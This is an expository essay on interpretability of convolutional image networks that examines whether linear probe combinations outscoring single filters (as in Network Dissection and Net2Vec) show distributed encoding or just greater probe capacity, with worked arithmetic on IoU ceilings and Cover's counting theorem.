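# Single filters against filter combinations: is a higher concept score evidence of distributed encoding or of a more flexible probe?

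## Scoring a concept on one filter and on many

Researchers who study image-recognition networks often want to know where a network encodes a concept such as "dog" or "wood". They show the network images whose contents people have labelled, record its internal activity, and measure how well that activity predicts the labels. They can measure this for a single filter, the smallest part of the network that responds to a visual pattern, or for a weighted sum of many filters. The weighted sum usually scores higher, and researchers often read the difference as evidence that the network spreads the concept over many filters. The difference could also arise because the weighted sum has hundreds of adjustable numbers and the single filter has one or two, since a more adjustable detector can fit labels better whatever the network has learned.

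### Filters, activation maps and labelled images

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers, each with a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a typical first-layer filter that spans 5 by 5 pixels and three colour channels, so it has 75 weights, plus a constant called the bias. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a two-dimensional activation map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Filters in the next layer do the same to the stack of maps below them, so deeper filters can respond to more complicated patterns, such as honeycombs or wheels.

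A *unit* is one such channel, consisting of a filter and the map it produces. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network common in this literature, has 512 units, each with a map of only 14 by 14 positions.

A researcher also needs images with known contents to say what a unit responds to. The standard collection is Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), which merges five older datasets into 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, from colours and materials up to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, such as "dog", a mask marks exactly which pixels show the concept. Scene and texture labels cover the full image. One pixel can carry several labels, so a point on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". An average colour appears in 59,250 images, but an average scene concept appears in only 38. Broden includes any concept with at least ten images, which is not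 many for fitting a detector with 512 weights.

### How Network Dissection scores one unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat each unit's activation map as a crude segmentation of the image and measure how well it picks out the pixels of each concept. Their method involves no training. They run all the Broden images through the network, collect the unit's activations at every position of every map, and find the value T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They choose T without using the labels and keep it the same for every concept.

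They then enlarge each activation map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points smoothly. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T make up the unit's mask, M. (The order varies between studies. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, where they compared single units with combinations, threshold the small map first and enlarge it afterwards.) The concept score is the overlap between M and the labelled mask L:

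IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two masks share divided by the area that either one covers. Both areas are totals over all images that have at least one label from the concept's category. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, its label is the one with the highest IoU.

A cut-off of 0.04 is partly lax, but less so than it sounds, because IoU is a harsh measure. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the dogs cover 3,000, and the two share 500. Half of what the unit marks is dog, but the IoU is only 500/3,500, or about 0.14. The fixed threshold also limits how high the IoU can go. A unit's mask takes up roughly 0.5% of all pixels, so for a concept that takes up 5% of them, the IoU cannot go much above 0.1, even if every pixel the unit marks is correct. In a longer account of the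 method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors found in a network but leave the ranking of networks stable.

Many units pass this rule. In the slides for their conference talk, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) count 81 object detectors among the 256 units in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, here trained to classify scenes. The 81 units cover 40 different objects, and the best "car" unit shown has an IoU of 0.13. On the project's web page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show "dog" units with IoUs of about 0.2 in three larger networks. Those networks were also trained only to classify scenes, without labels for dogs.

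Bau's group later revised the method. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold at the top 1% of activations, takes masks from a separate segmentation network, and computes scores on held-out images. One VGG-16 unit in that study has an IoU of only 9.0% with airplanes, yet a threshold on its peak activation separates airplane photographs from other photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Locating an airplane's pixels is harder than detecting that a picture contains an airplane. A comparison between one unit and many therefore has to use the same measure for both.

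### From one unit to a linear probe

The usual way to score many units at once is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a kind of thermometer for networks. The researcher freezes the network, takes the activations of one layer, and trains a small classifier on them. Only the classifier learns. For a yes-or-no concept and a layer of K units, it computes

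p = σ(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K)

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼ is its weight, b is a bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For whole-image labels, aⱼ is commonly the average over the unit's activation map, so the probe has only one weight per unit. Without this pooling, as Alain and Bengio note, an early layer of the Inception v3 network has a few million features. For pixel labels, the researcher can apply the same formula at every position to get a mask.

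If every weight except wⱼ is zero, the formula becomes p = σ(b + wⱼaⱼ). When wⱼ is positive, p exceeds ½ exactly when aⱼ exceeds −b/wⱼ, so the probe is a threshold on one unit. A single unit is therefore a linear probe with one non-zero weight, as Fong and Vedaldi also point out about their own method. Weighted combinations thus include all single-unit detectors.

A guarantee follows from this nesting. Write Loss(w, b) for the probe's error on the training images. Then

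lowest Loss(w, b) over all w  ≤  lowest Loss(w, b) over w with one non-zero weight

because everything available on the right is also available on the left. The best combination can never fit the training data worse than the best unit does. Nothing about neural networks entered the argument, so it holds equally for meaningless labels.

In practice the combination nearly always fits the training images strictly better. If the best single-unit probe also gives a little weight to another unit j, the training error under logistic loss initially changes at a rate equal to the average of (p − y)·aⱼ over the training images, where y is the true label, 1 or 0. Unless that average is exactly zero, a small weight of the right sign lowers the error. The average is almost never exactly zero in a finite set of images, even for a unit unrelated to the concept, and there are 511 other units to draw on.

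However, the guarantee covers only the quantity that the fitting minimises, and only if both sides minimise the same one. If someone trains the weights on logistic loss but picks the best unit by IoU, then reports IoU for both, the guarantee no longer applies, and the combination could score lower even on the training images. The threshold and bias also have to be set in the same way. If the probe learns its own bias while the unit keeps Network Dissection's 0.5% rule, part of any gap comes from a better-placed threshold and would remain even if the combination used only that one unit. Optimisation is a smaller worry, since Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear probe with this kind of loss is a convex problem with no suboptimal local minima, though a researcher can still stop training too early.

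The inequality does not cover new images. A *held-out score* is measured on images that nobody used to choose units or to fit weights and thresholds, and on those images the combination may score higher or lower than the single filter. Alain and Bengio cite work in which large networks fitted entirely random labels on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and warn that a probe with enough features to do the same would give meaningless measurements. A probe's *capacity* is the range of labelings it can fit, regardless of what the network has learned.

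### Local and distributed encoding

In a *local* encoding, one unit carries all the layer's information about the concept. For example, if unit 7 is on for every picture of a dog and off for everything else, reading the other units as well would not help detect dogs.

In a *distributed* encoding, a probe can read the concept well only from several units together, because each carries part of the information. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pictures of dogs, cats, handbags and cars. Unit A responds to fur and is on for dogs and cats. Unit B responds to leather straps and is on for handbags and dogs, because the dogs wear collars. Half the pictures that either unit picks out are not dogs, so each unit alone has an IoU of 0.5 for dogs, counting pictures instead of pixels. If the probe adds the two activations and requires a total above 1.5, it picks out only the dogs. The IoU rises to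 1, and the gain reflects real information that neither unit had alone.

The distinction is older than these networks. Neuroscientists use the term *grandmother cell*, originally a joke, for a neuron that responds to one's grandmother and nothing else. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. This shows that the two concepts share a neuron, but not that either one is distributed, since that neuron could still be the only one that carries information about Aniston. The same gap weakens Fong and Vedaldi's argument that a layer must use combinations because it has far fewer units than there are concepts to represent. That seems right for the layer as a whole, but not necessarily for any given concept, since "dog" might have a unit to itself while rarer concepts share.

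"Distributed" also has two meanings, which an essay from the AI company Anthropic calls composition and superposition. In composition, independent features combine to describe a thing, as fur and collar do for the dog above. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so features share units. A combination of units can outscore the best single unit in either case, so the score alone does not distinguish them.

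Whether an encoding counts as local also depends on the axes used to read the layer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network in which no single unit matches either of two input variables, but after a rotation of the axes, each variable lies along one of them. A linear probe can absorb such a rotation into its weights, whereas single-unit scores can change drastically. When Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer at random, the number of distinct detectors fell by 80%.

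### Two readings of a higher score

When a combination outscores the best unit, the encoding may be distributed, or the probe may have used its extra capacity to fit the labels. Both can contribute to the higher score for the same concept. The first explanation has become close to a default in the field. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) describes weighted vectors over units as the standard way to represent a concept and single units as potentially too simple.

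The choice between scoring a concept on one filter and on many determines whether a label such as "dog unit" means much. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) imagine a chest X-ray model whose "lung opacity" unit actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. A doctor who trusts the label could harm a patient. Their framework scores single units, linear combinations and probes with the same similarity measures. A flexible probe can pick up hospital markings as easily as a unit can.

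The choice also affects which network looks easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran online experiments with 481 people, who saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and then had to pick which of two further images shared the pattern. In ResNet50, they were right 76.2% of the time for units and 85.1% for directions that mix units, which the researchers extracted by a form of matrix factorisation. In VGG-16 the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. The two networks are therefore about equal when judged by units, but ResNet50 is ahead when judged by learned directions. The factorisation used no concept labels, so fitting the labels cannot explain the higher scores for directions. These scores are therefore better evidence for mixed directions than a probe's score would be, although they measure how coherent a set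 of images looks to people, not how well a layer detects a named concept.

The difference between distributed encoding and a flexible probe matters even more when intervening on a network. Switching off one unit removes what the layer holds about dogs if "dog" is local, but leaves most of the information if it is distributed. If flexibility is mistaken for distribution, an edit along the probe's weights would disturb hundreds of units, many of which received their weight by chance. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested directly how many units a classification depends on by forcing units of VGG-16 to output zero. The intact network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the four most important units of the last convolutional layer, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, barely above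 chance. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. Recognizing ski resorts therefore depended on more than one unit, but on a small fraction of the layer.

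## The experiments in which combinations won, and what was unequal in them

Two studies did much to establish that vision networks spread concepts over many filters. In 2014, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik counted how many filters a classifier needs to recognise an object. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi compared the best single filter with a learned combination on more than a thousand concepts, and the combination usually scored higher. Neither study compared single filters and combinations on equal terms, and some of the differences favoured the single filter.

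### Counting filters for PASCAL objects

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for grandmother cells in AlexNet. They defined a grandmother cell for cats as one that responds strongly to all cats and to nothing else. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around objects of 20 classes. For each boxed object, they took the strongest activation in each of the 256 maps of the fifth convolutional layer (conv5), giving one number per filter.

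They scored each filter by average precision (AP). To score a filter on cats, for example, they ranked all the objects by how strongly the filter responded to them. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of objects so far that are cats, and recall is the share of all cats found so far. AP averages precision over all levels of recall, and it reaches 1 only if every cat ranks above everything else. AP depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't require a threshold.

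For most classes, precision fell steeply at modest recall, even for the five best filters. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had a filter that resembled a grandmother cell.

Agrawal and his co-authors then trained a linear support vector machine for each class. Like a linear probe, this classifier puts one weight on each filter. They ranked the filters by the size of their weights, kept the top k, and trained a new classifier on those alone. The table shows, for ten of the classes, how many filters it took to reach 50% and 90% of the AP obtained with all 256.

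| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| TV | 2 | 25 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Chair | 5 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

These figures are for a network trained only on ImageNet. After further training on PASCAL, some classes needed fewer filters (the number for cows fell from 100 to 50). The median class needed 40 filters to reach 90%. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that conv5 is mostly a distributed code with a few grandmother-like filters.

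The counts of filters needed to reach half of full AP are upper limits. Forty filters chosen by weight were enough for the median class, but some other set of ten might have done as well. The counts are also coarse, because the next sizes tested after 50 were 80 and 100, so "80" means somewhere between 51 and 80. And half of full AP is easier to reach for some classes than for others. A random ranking has an AP roughly equal to the share of objects that belong to the class, and "person" is by far the most common class in PASCAL. One filter can therefore reach half of full AP for "person" while distinguishing the class less well than it would need to for "sofa".

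The researchers also compared each class's 50 highest-weighted filters and found little overlap between classes, which they read as a further sign of distributed encoding. This evidence is even weaker, because they took 50 filters for every class whether or not it needed that many. The lists could also differ if each class had one good filter.

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, gave single filters more help. They tested whether filters detect parts of objects, such as wheels and heads. For each filter and part, they fitted a small regression that moved and resized the filter's detections to match the part's true box, and they set no minimum activation. A combination was a set of filters whose detections they pooled without weights, and a genetic algorithm searched for the set with the highest AP. Each filter therefore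 had the same help alone as in a combination. Even so, only 34 of 105 parts emerged in AlexNet. When people looked at the images that most activated each filter, they matched an average of 7% of filters per object class to a part, and most filters to nothing consistent. If no filter or combination detects a part well, the search has found neither a local nor a distributed encoding of it.

### How Net2Vec compared one filter with all of them

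Fong and Vedaldi ran the comparison on a much larger scale, using the Broden images and concepts. For each concept, their method, Net2Vec, learns a weight for every filter in a layer. They studied all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and one late layer each of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet or on the Places365 collection of scenes. They also studied five *self-supervised* AlexNets, which learned without human labels, for example by tracking objects through video or predicting sound.

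One of their two tasks was segmentation, for the 682 concepts with pixel masks. The single filter followed Network Dissection: it marks the positions where its activation A_k exceeds the threshold T_k, which it does at 0.5% of all positions. (From here on, a filter *fires* where it exceeds this threshold.) The researchers chose the filter with the highest IoU on training images and reported its IoU on validation images. For the combination, they computed

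M(x) = σ(Σ_k w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k])

where the bracket is 1 where filter k fires and 0 elsewhere. A pixel counts as part of the concept if M exceeds ½, which happens exactly when the weighted sum is above zero. So the combination does not receive the activations themselves, only a map for each filter of where it fires.

The weights were learned by stochastic gradient descent, in 30 passes over the training images that contain the concept. The loss compared the predicted mask with the true one pixel by pixel, and it counted concept pixels more heavily for smaller concepts. A concept pixel counts four times as much as a background pixel if the concept covers 20% of its images on average, and 99 times as much if it covers 1%.

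The other task was to classify whether a given concept appeared anywhere in an image, for 1,189 concepts. The combination was the linear probe described earlier, applied to the average of each activation map, so it had a learned bias and no thresholds on the activations. Images with and without the concept appeared equally often in training and validation, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. To score fewer filters, Fong and Vedaldi used the 2014 method of keeping the F filters with the largest absolute weights, then relearning the weights and bias for those filters. The single-filter classifier is the case F = 1.

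### What they found

On average, the combination scored higher than the single filter on both tasks in every layer. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination equalled or beat the single filter in AlexNet.

| Layer | Filters in the layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 192 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 384 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
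| conv4 | 256 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Some gains were large, up to 0.4 in IoU and 50 percentage points in accuracy. The advantage does not simply grow with the number of weights, because conv1 has the fewest filters and the highest share in segmentation.

The table counts ties as successes, which matters most in conv1. Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* lists concepts such as "patio", "cockpit" and "forklift" for which even the best conv1 filter has a validation IoU of 0.0000, so any combination at least ties and counts as a success.

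The combination's IoU was five to six times the single filter's in the self-supervised networks, against two to four times in the networks trained on ImageNet or Places365. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that self-supervised networks encode these concepts in a more distributed way. This is plausible, since training without class labels does less to favor a separate filter for a class such as dogs. But the ratio also tends to be larger when the single filter's IoU is small. An improvement from 0.02 to 0.10 is fivefold, while one from 0.10 to 0.25 is two and a half times, although it adds more IoU.

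The conv5 score also depended on the number of filters combined. In classification, most categories levelled off by about 50 filters, and scenes by about 15. In segmentation, scores peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Among individual concepts, "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as filters were added, "bird" and "cow" peaked early and then fell slightly, and "bottle" and "chair" scored best with one filter, though still poorly.

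The cases in which the combination lost have fairly clear causes. In conv5 classification, it lost for 133 concepts, of which 103 had at most 20 positive training images and all but one had fewer than 100. With 256 weights and 20 examples, a probe easily fits chance patterns in the training set. In segmentation, the concepts for which the combination lost either had few examples or covered less than about 1% of the image, which is less than two of the 13 by 13 positions in a conv5 map.

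The weighted loss probably made results worse for small concepts. With these weights, the ideal prediction includes a pixel in the mask when its chance of showing the concept exceeds the concept's average share of the image. For a concept that covers 1% of its images, a 2% chance is enough, so the mask is much too big and the IoU falls.

Fong and Vedaldi attribute some of the falling scores to unstable learning that ends in a poor solution. Since fitting such a probe is a convex problem, the optimiser must have stopped early or taken steps that were too large. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021), which builds on Net2Vec, reports that repeated runs for one concept gave different weights. To address this, it averaged over several runs and used a loss closer to IoU.

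All of these problems put the combination at a disadvantage. Fong and Vedaldi also chose the filter and fitted the weights on training images, then reported scores on validation images, a precaution that Network Dissection did not take. Memorising training labels does not improve a probe's score on new images and usually lowers it, so overfitting alone cannot explain why combinations scored higher on average. The remaining explanations are that the other filters add information, or that single filters and combinations were tested under different conditions.

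### A threshold that caps the single filter

In segmentation, the combination had weights fitted to each concept, while the single filter had nothing fitted. The single filter fires at 0.5% of positions whether the concept is "sky" or "earring", which limits its IoU for common concepts.

Take 1,000 images with 100 positions each, or 100,000 positions in all. Dogs appear in 5% of the images, which is 50, and cover 20% of each, which is 20 positions. They therefore occupy 1,000 positions, or 1% of the total. A filter can fire at only 500. Even if all 500 are on dogs, its IoU is 500/1,000 = 0.5, and no single filter can do better. In general, if a concept covers a share c of all positions, and c is larger than 0.005, the ceiling is

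IoU ≤ 0.005 / c

A combination can exceed the single-filter ceiling because it can join the areas of several filters. Suppose filters A and B are both active at all 1,000 dog positions and silent everywhere else, but A responds most strongly to heads and B to bodies. With a threshold just above zero, either filter alone would find all 1,000 positions and have an IoU of 1. Under the 0.5% rule, each marks only its strongest 500 and scores 0.5. If those two sets do not overlap, a combination with equal weights marks all 1,000 and scores 1. The encoding is still not distributed, because either filter alone is enough to identify the dog positions perfectly.

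Real layers contain such near-duplicates. Zhou and colleagues' 81 object detectors in AlexNet covered only 40 different objects. In a network that generates pictures of living rooms, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found that 65 of 512 units matched sofas.

The ceiling may also explain the odd results for colours. Broden has eleven colours, and almost every image has colour labels. If the eleven divide up nearly all the pixels, an average colour covers about 9% of them, so a filter that covers 0.5% of positions cannot have an IoU above about 0.055. Fong and Vedaldi list best-filter scores of 0.04 for green, 0.03 for yellow and 0.07 for orange in conv1, where one would expect to find filters for single colours. They also report that combinations did up to four times better than single filters on colours, and that conv5 needed 128 filters to peak on them. A combination needs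 at least 18 such filters to cover 9% of positions, regardless of how the layer encodes colour.

The repair is to fit the single filter's threshold to each concept on training images. *GAN Dissection* set a precedent for this. Bau and colleagues chose the threshold t for each unit and concept by maximising

I(unit > t; concept) / H(unit > t, concept)

on a separate validation set. The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the unit is above t at a pixel reveals about whether the concept is there. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the two together. The ratio is 1 when each determines the other completely.

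For a comparison that reports IoU, it is simpler to choose the single filter's threshold by the highest IoU on the training images. The combination should be treated the same way, with its weights fitted on the raw activations and the cut-off for the weighted sum chosen by training IoU instead of fixed at ½. This would also correct the oversized masks that the weighted loss produces. The published Net2Vec scores cannot show how much of the segmentation gain would remain, because every version of the single filter in them used the 0.5% rule.

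### A combination without a bias

The segmentation formula has no bias, so no choice of weights can make the combination fire only when two units are on together, as the fur-and-collar example required. Where only the fur unit fires, the sum equals that unit's weight, which must be zero or negative to exclude cats. The collar unit's weight must also be zero or negative, to exclude handbags. The sum for a dog, where both units fire, therefore cannot be positive. No other filter can replace the bias, because none fires at more than 0.5% of positions.

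Net2Vec's segmentation probe can therefore join the areas of several filters, or use one filter to cancel another, but it cannot require two features at once. Requiring both is one of the clearest forms of distributed encoding, so the experiment may have missed real cases while giving higher scores for merely joining areas. Giving both sides a bias would fix this and adds only one parameter per concept. For a single filter on raw activations, the bias and the threshold are equivalent, so the repair above already supplies it.

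A smaller mismatch arises when the maps are enlarged. According to *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Net2Vec enlarges the weighted sum before it applies the sigmoid. Bilinear interpolation spreads each firing position into its neighbours, with values that fade from 1 to 0. If one filter has a positive weight and the rest have zero weight, the sum is above zero everywhere in this blur, so the mask includes all of it. Thresholding the single filter's enlarged map at ½ gives a much smaller mask from the same activations.

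Fong and Vedaldi note in the supplement that a combination reduced to one filter sometimes scores differently from that filter alone, and they attribute this to the learned weight. But multiplying a sum by a positive number cannot change its sign. The blurred edges are a more likely cause, and using the same function to turn maps into masks for single filters and combinations would remove the difference.

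### No images without the concept

Net2Vec trained and scored its segmentation only on images that contain the concept, so a dog detector that also fires on every cat is penalized only for cats that appear in the same image as a dog.

Single filters and combinations were both scored in this way, but only combinations could take advantage of it. In the example above, a detector that marks every position in the 50 dog images covers 5,000 positions, of which 1,000 are dog, so its IoU is 0.2. That would beat many of the single-filter scores in this literature. If all 1,000 images were scored, marking every position would give an IoU of only 0.01. A single filter can mark only 500 positions, but a combination of 256 filters can come much closer to marking every position in the dog images, and its training rewards it for doing so.

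The problem is clearest for textures, because a texture label covers the whole image. Fong and Vedaldi list a conv5 filter with an IoU of 0.37 for "dotted" and 0.42 for "honeycombed". If every image contains the texture and every pixel carries the label, the filter cannot fire on a wrong pixel, and the IoU is the share of the area where it fires. A single filter fires at only 0.5% of positions overall, so a score this high still shows that it fires far more often on dotted things, but the same score from a combination could mean nothing. Fong and Vedaldi sensibly left textures and scenes out of their segmentation averages, but the same effect exists in a weaker form for any object that fills much of its images.

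The best single filter was also chosen using only images that contain the concept, which makes the choice less reliable. For "train", the filter chosen in conv5 was filter 96. When Fong and Vedaldi ranked images by how strongly they activate this filter, the first image with a train came 27th. Most of the top images for the learned combination showed trains or things that look like them, such as buses. This favours the combination without relying on IoU. However, a selection that included images without trains might have chosen a different filter, and the fair comparison is with the filter chosen that way.

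A probe trained only on images with the concept can also learn the concept's usual surroundings. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) tested this by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. Compared with arbitrary backgrounds, the average IoU of Net2Vec combinations for airplanes was 11.3% higher on fields and 19.9% lower indoors.

To fix this, researchers should include images without the concept when they choose the filter, fit the weights and thresholds, and compute the score. Network Dissection computes IoU over all images with labels of the concept's category, and a comparison of filters with combinations can do the same. Images of look-alikes, such as cats and sheep for a dog detector, are especially useful. The classification tasks of 2014 and 2018 did not have this flaw because both included many negative examples.

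### The wrong single filter

In classification, the single filter had a fitted weight and bias, so the fixed threshold did not affect the comparison. But the filter may not have been the best one, because Fong and Vedaldi chose the filter with the largest absolute weight in the full probe. That weight measures what a filter contributes alongside all the others, not how well it classifies alone.

A filter's weight in the full probe can be a poor guide to how well the filter detects a concept alone. If two filters detect dogs equally well, the probe may split the weight between them, so that neither has the largest weight. A filter that detects cats may get a large negative weight because it cancels false alarms, though it is a poor dog detector by itself. A filter with activations ten times smaller also needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect.

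The supplement contains signs that this happened. On the balanced validation set, where chance is 50%, the "best" conv1 filter scored only 49% for "cat", 48% for "dog", 47% for "horse" and 44% for "train". Probably no conv1 filter detects dogs well, and a useless filter can score slightly below 50% by chance. Still, a single-filter score below chance is a weak baseline for a probe with 64 weights. It is unclear how far the problem extends into conv5, where the scores are higher and a poor choice of filter is harder to spot.

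The remedy is to fit a one-weight probe to every filter in the layer, pick the one with the highest training accuracy, and report its accuracy on held-out images. For conv5 this means 256 very small fits per concept.

The segmentation comparison chose its single filter by that filter's own training IoU, so this objection does not apply to its headline results. It does apply to the curves on both tasks that show scores rising with the number of filters, because those ranked filters by weight. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023), which still treats Net2Vec as the state of the art, forms a smaller combination by setting all but the top k weights to zero. This handicaps small combinations further unless the remaining weights are refitted, because those weights were tuned to work with the removed filters. Better ways to choose k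 filters exist and would lower the filter counts from both studies.

The oldest experiment is the cleanest on this point. In their search for grandmother cells, Agrawal and colleagues ranked each filter by its own AP, which needs no threshold, and tested it against objects of all 19 other classes. Even so, for most classes no single filter came close to detecting all the objects of that class and nothing else. This is better evidence against a simple one-filter code than Net2Vec's larger gains, although it covers only 20 classes and one layer. It also does not show whether the missing information is in the other filters or whether the layer separates similar classes, such as cows and sheep, poorly.

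### Two cut-offs for one count

To report their results in Network Dissection's style, Fong and Vedaldi counted a single filter as a detector if its IoU exceeded the usual 0.04, but a combination only if its IoU exceeded 0.20. Because combinations had to score five times as high, the detector counts understate their advantage. The average scores and the percentages in the table above use no cut-off, so this difference does not affect them.

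Zhou and colleagues applied each cut-off to every network alike, so their finding that the ranking of networks is stable under other cut-offs doesn't apply when single filters and combinations are given different cut-offs. A researcher who sets the two cut-offs separately can make either one score higher.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the value 0.04 is surprisingly low and unexplained. But the fixed threshold makes 0.04 too strict for some concepts. By the formula above, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of all positions has a maximum score below 0.04, so no filter could count as its detector.

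*On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) requires both an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 75%. The accuracy condition adds little for small objects. If a concept covers 1% of the pixels, a unit that never fires still has 99% accuracy.

A fair count fits thresholds for both single filters and combinations, then applies the same cut-off to both. It is better still to plot the number of detectors against the cut-off for each, to show whether combinations lead at every cut-off or only at a favorable one.

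## How a combination can win when one unit carries the concept

Even with matched thresholds, images and cut-offs, a combination can outscore the best unit for reasons other than distributed encoding. One is overfitting to the training images, which a validation set can reveal because it raises only the training score. The extra weights can also add real information from other units, which raises the held-out score too. That gain can be large even when only one unit responds to the concept.

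### How many labelings a probe can produce

A linear probe divides the images with a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line, and gives one label to everything on each side. One measure of its capacity is the number of different labelings it can produce for N images. The count is due to Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*:

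C(N, K) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to K−1

Here K is the number of adjustable values in the probe, including the bias, and (N−1 choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things from N−1. The formula holds for images in *general position*. If each image is represented by its list of activations followed by a 1 for the bias, this means that any K or fewer of these lists are linearly independent. Duplicate photographs, for example, would break this condition and lower the count.

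Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding images one at a time. Take any labeling of N images that some hyperplane can produce. If one of the hyperplanes that produce it also passes through the new image, a tiny shift puts the new image on either side, so the old labeling leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one adjustable value, so the number of labelings that double is C(N, K−1), and

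C(N+1, K) = C(N, K) + C(N, K−1)

A single image can have either label, so C(1, K) = 2, and repeating the step gives the sum above. With two units and a bias, K is 3, and a probe can produce 14 of the 16 possible labelings of four images. If the images are at the corners of a square, the two missing labelings are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

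When the number of images N is no larger than the number of probe parameters K, the probe can fit all 2^N possible labelings. A probe on 256 filters with a bias has 257 parameters, so it can fit any labeling of up to 257 images. On 514 images, it can fit exactly half of all labelings.

A threshold on one unit can produce far fewer labelings than a combination can. It sorts N images by activation and splits them at one point, and either side can be positive, which gives 2N labelings. For 40 images, that is 80 per unit, or at most 20,480 across all 256 units, out of about 10^12 possible labelings. So if one unit labels 40 training images perfectly, chance is a very poor explanation, since random labels would allow this at most once in 54 million tries. A combination's perfect score on the same images is not evidence that the units encode the concept, because the combination can produce every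 possible labeling.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted a linear probe in a late layer of ResNet50 for each of 148 Broden objects, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes classified every training image correctly. The layer has far more than 100 activations, so by Cover's count the probes would have done as well on random labels.

When each image has one label, a probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels depends heavily on pooling. AlexNet's conv5 gives 256 values per image if each map is averaged but 43,264 if not, enough to fit any labels on more than 40,000 images. With pixel labels, each position is an example, so twenty images supply 3,380 examples in conv5, far too many for a probe with 257 adjustable values to fit arbitrary labels. But neighbouring positions look alike and usually share a label, so the number of independent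 examples is closer to the number of objects than to the number of positions.

### The cost of fitting noise

Suppose a concept appears in half of all images. One of 256 units has the activation y + noise, where y is again the label (1 or 0) and the noise is normally distributed with variance 1. The best threshold for this unit is ½, which labels Φ(½) = 69% of images correctly, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The other 255 units are pure noise, each independent of the rest.

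A simple probe weights each unit by the difference between its average activation with and without the concept. Each weight then has a random error with variance 4/N, where N is the number of training images, and the accuracy on new images is about

Φ( ½ / √(1 + 4·256/N) )

With 100 training images, the probe labels 56% of new images correctly, compared with about 95% of its training images. With 10,000 training images, its accuracy on new images rises to 68%. It approaches 69% but never exceeds it, because the other units add no information about the concept. This is consistent with Net2Vec, where combinations scored below single filters mostly on concepts with few positive images.

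### Picking the best unit is fitting too

A single-unit probe also has some flexibility, because the researcher chooses the unit. Suppose a researcher scores 256 units, all unrelated to the concept, on 100 images, half of which contain it. If each unit has a fixed threshold, its accuracy behaves like the share of heads in 100 coin tosses, with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 256 such scores lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, at 0.64. If the researcher also uses these images to choose each unit's threshold and which side of it counts as positive, the best score rises to about 0.68. On new images, the chosen unit's accuracy drops back to 0.50.

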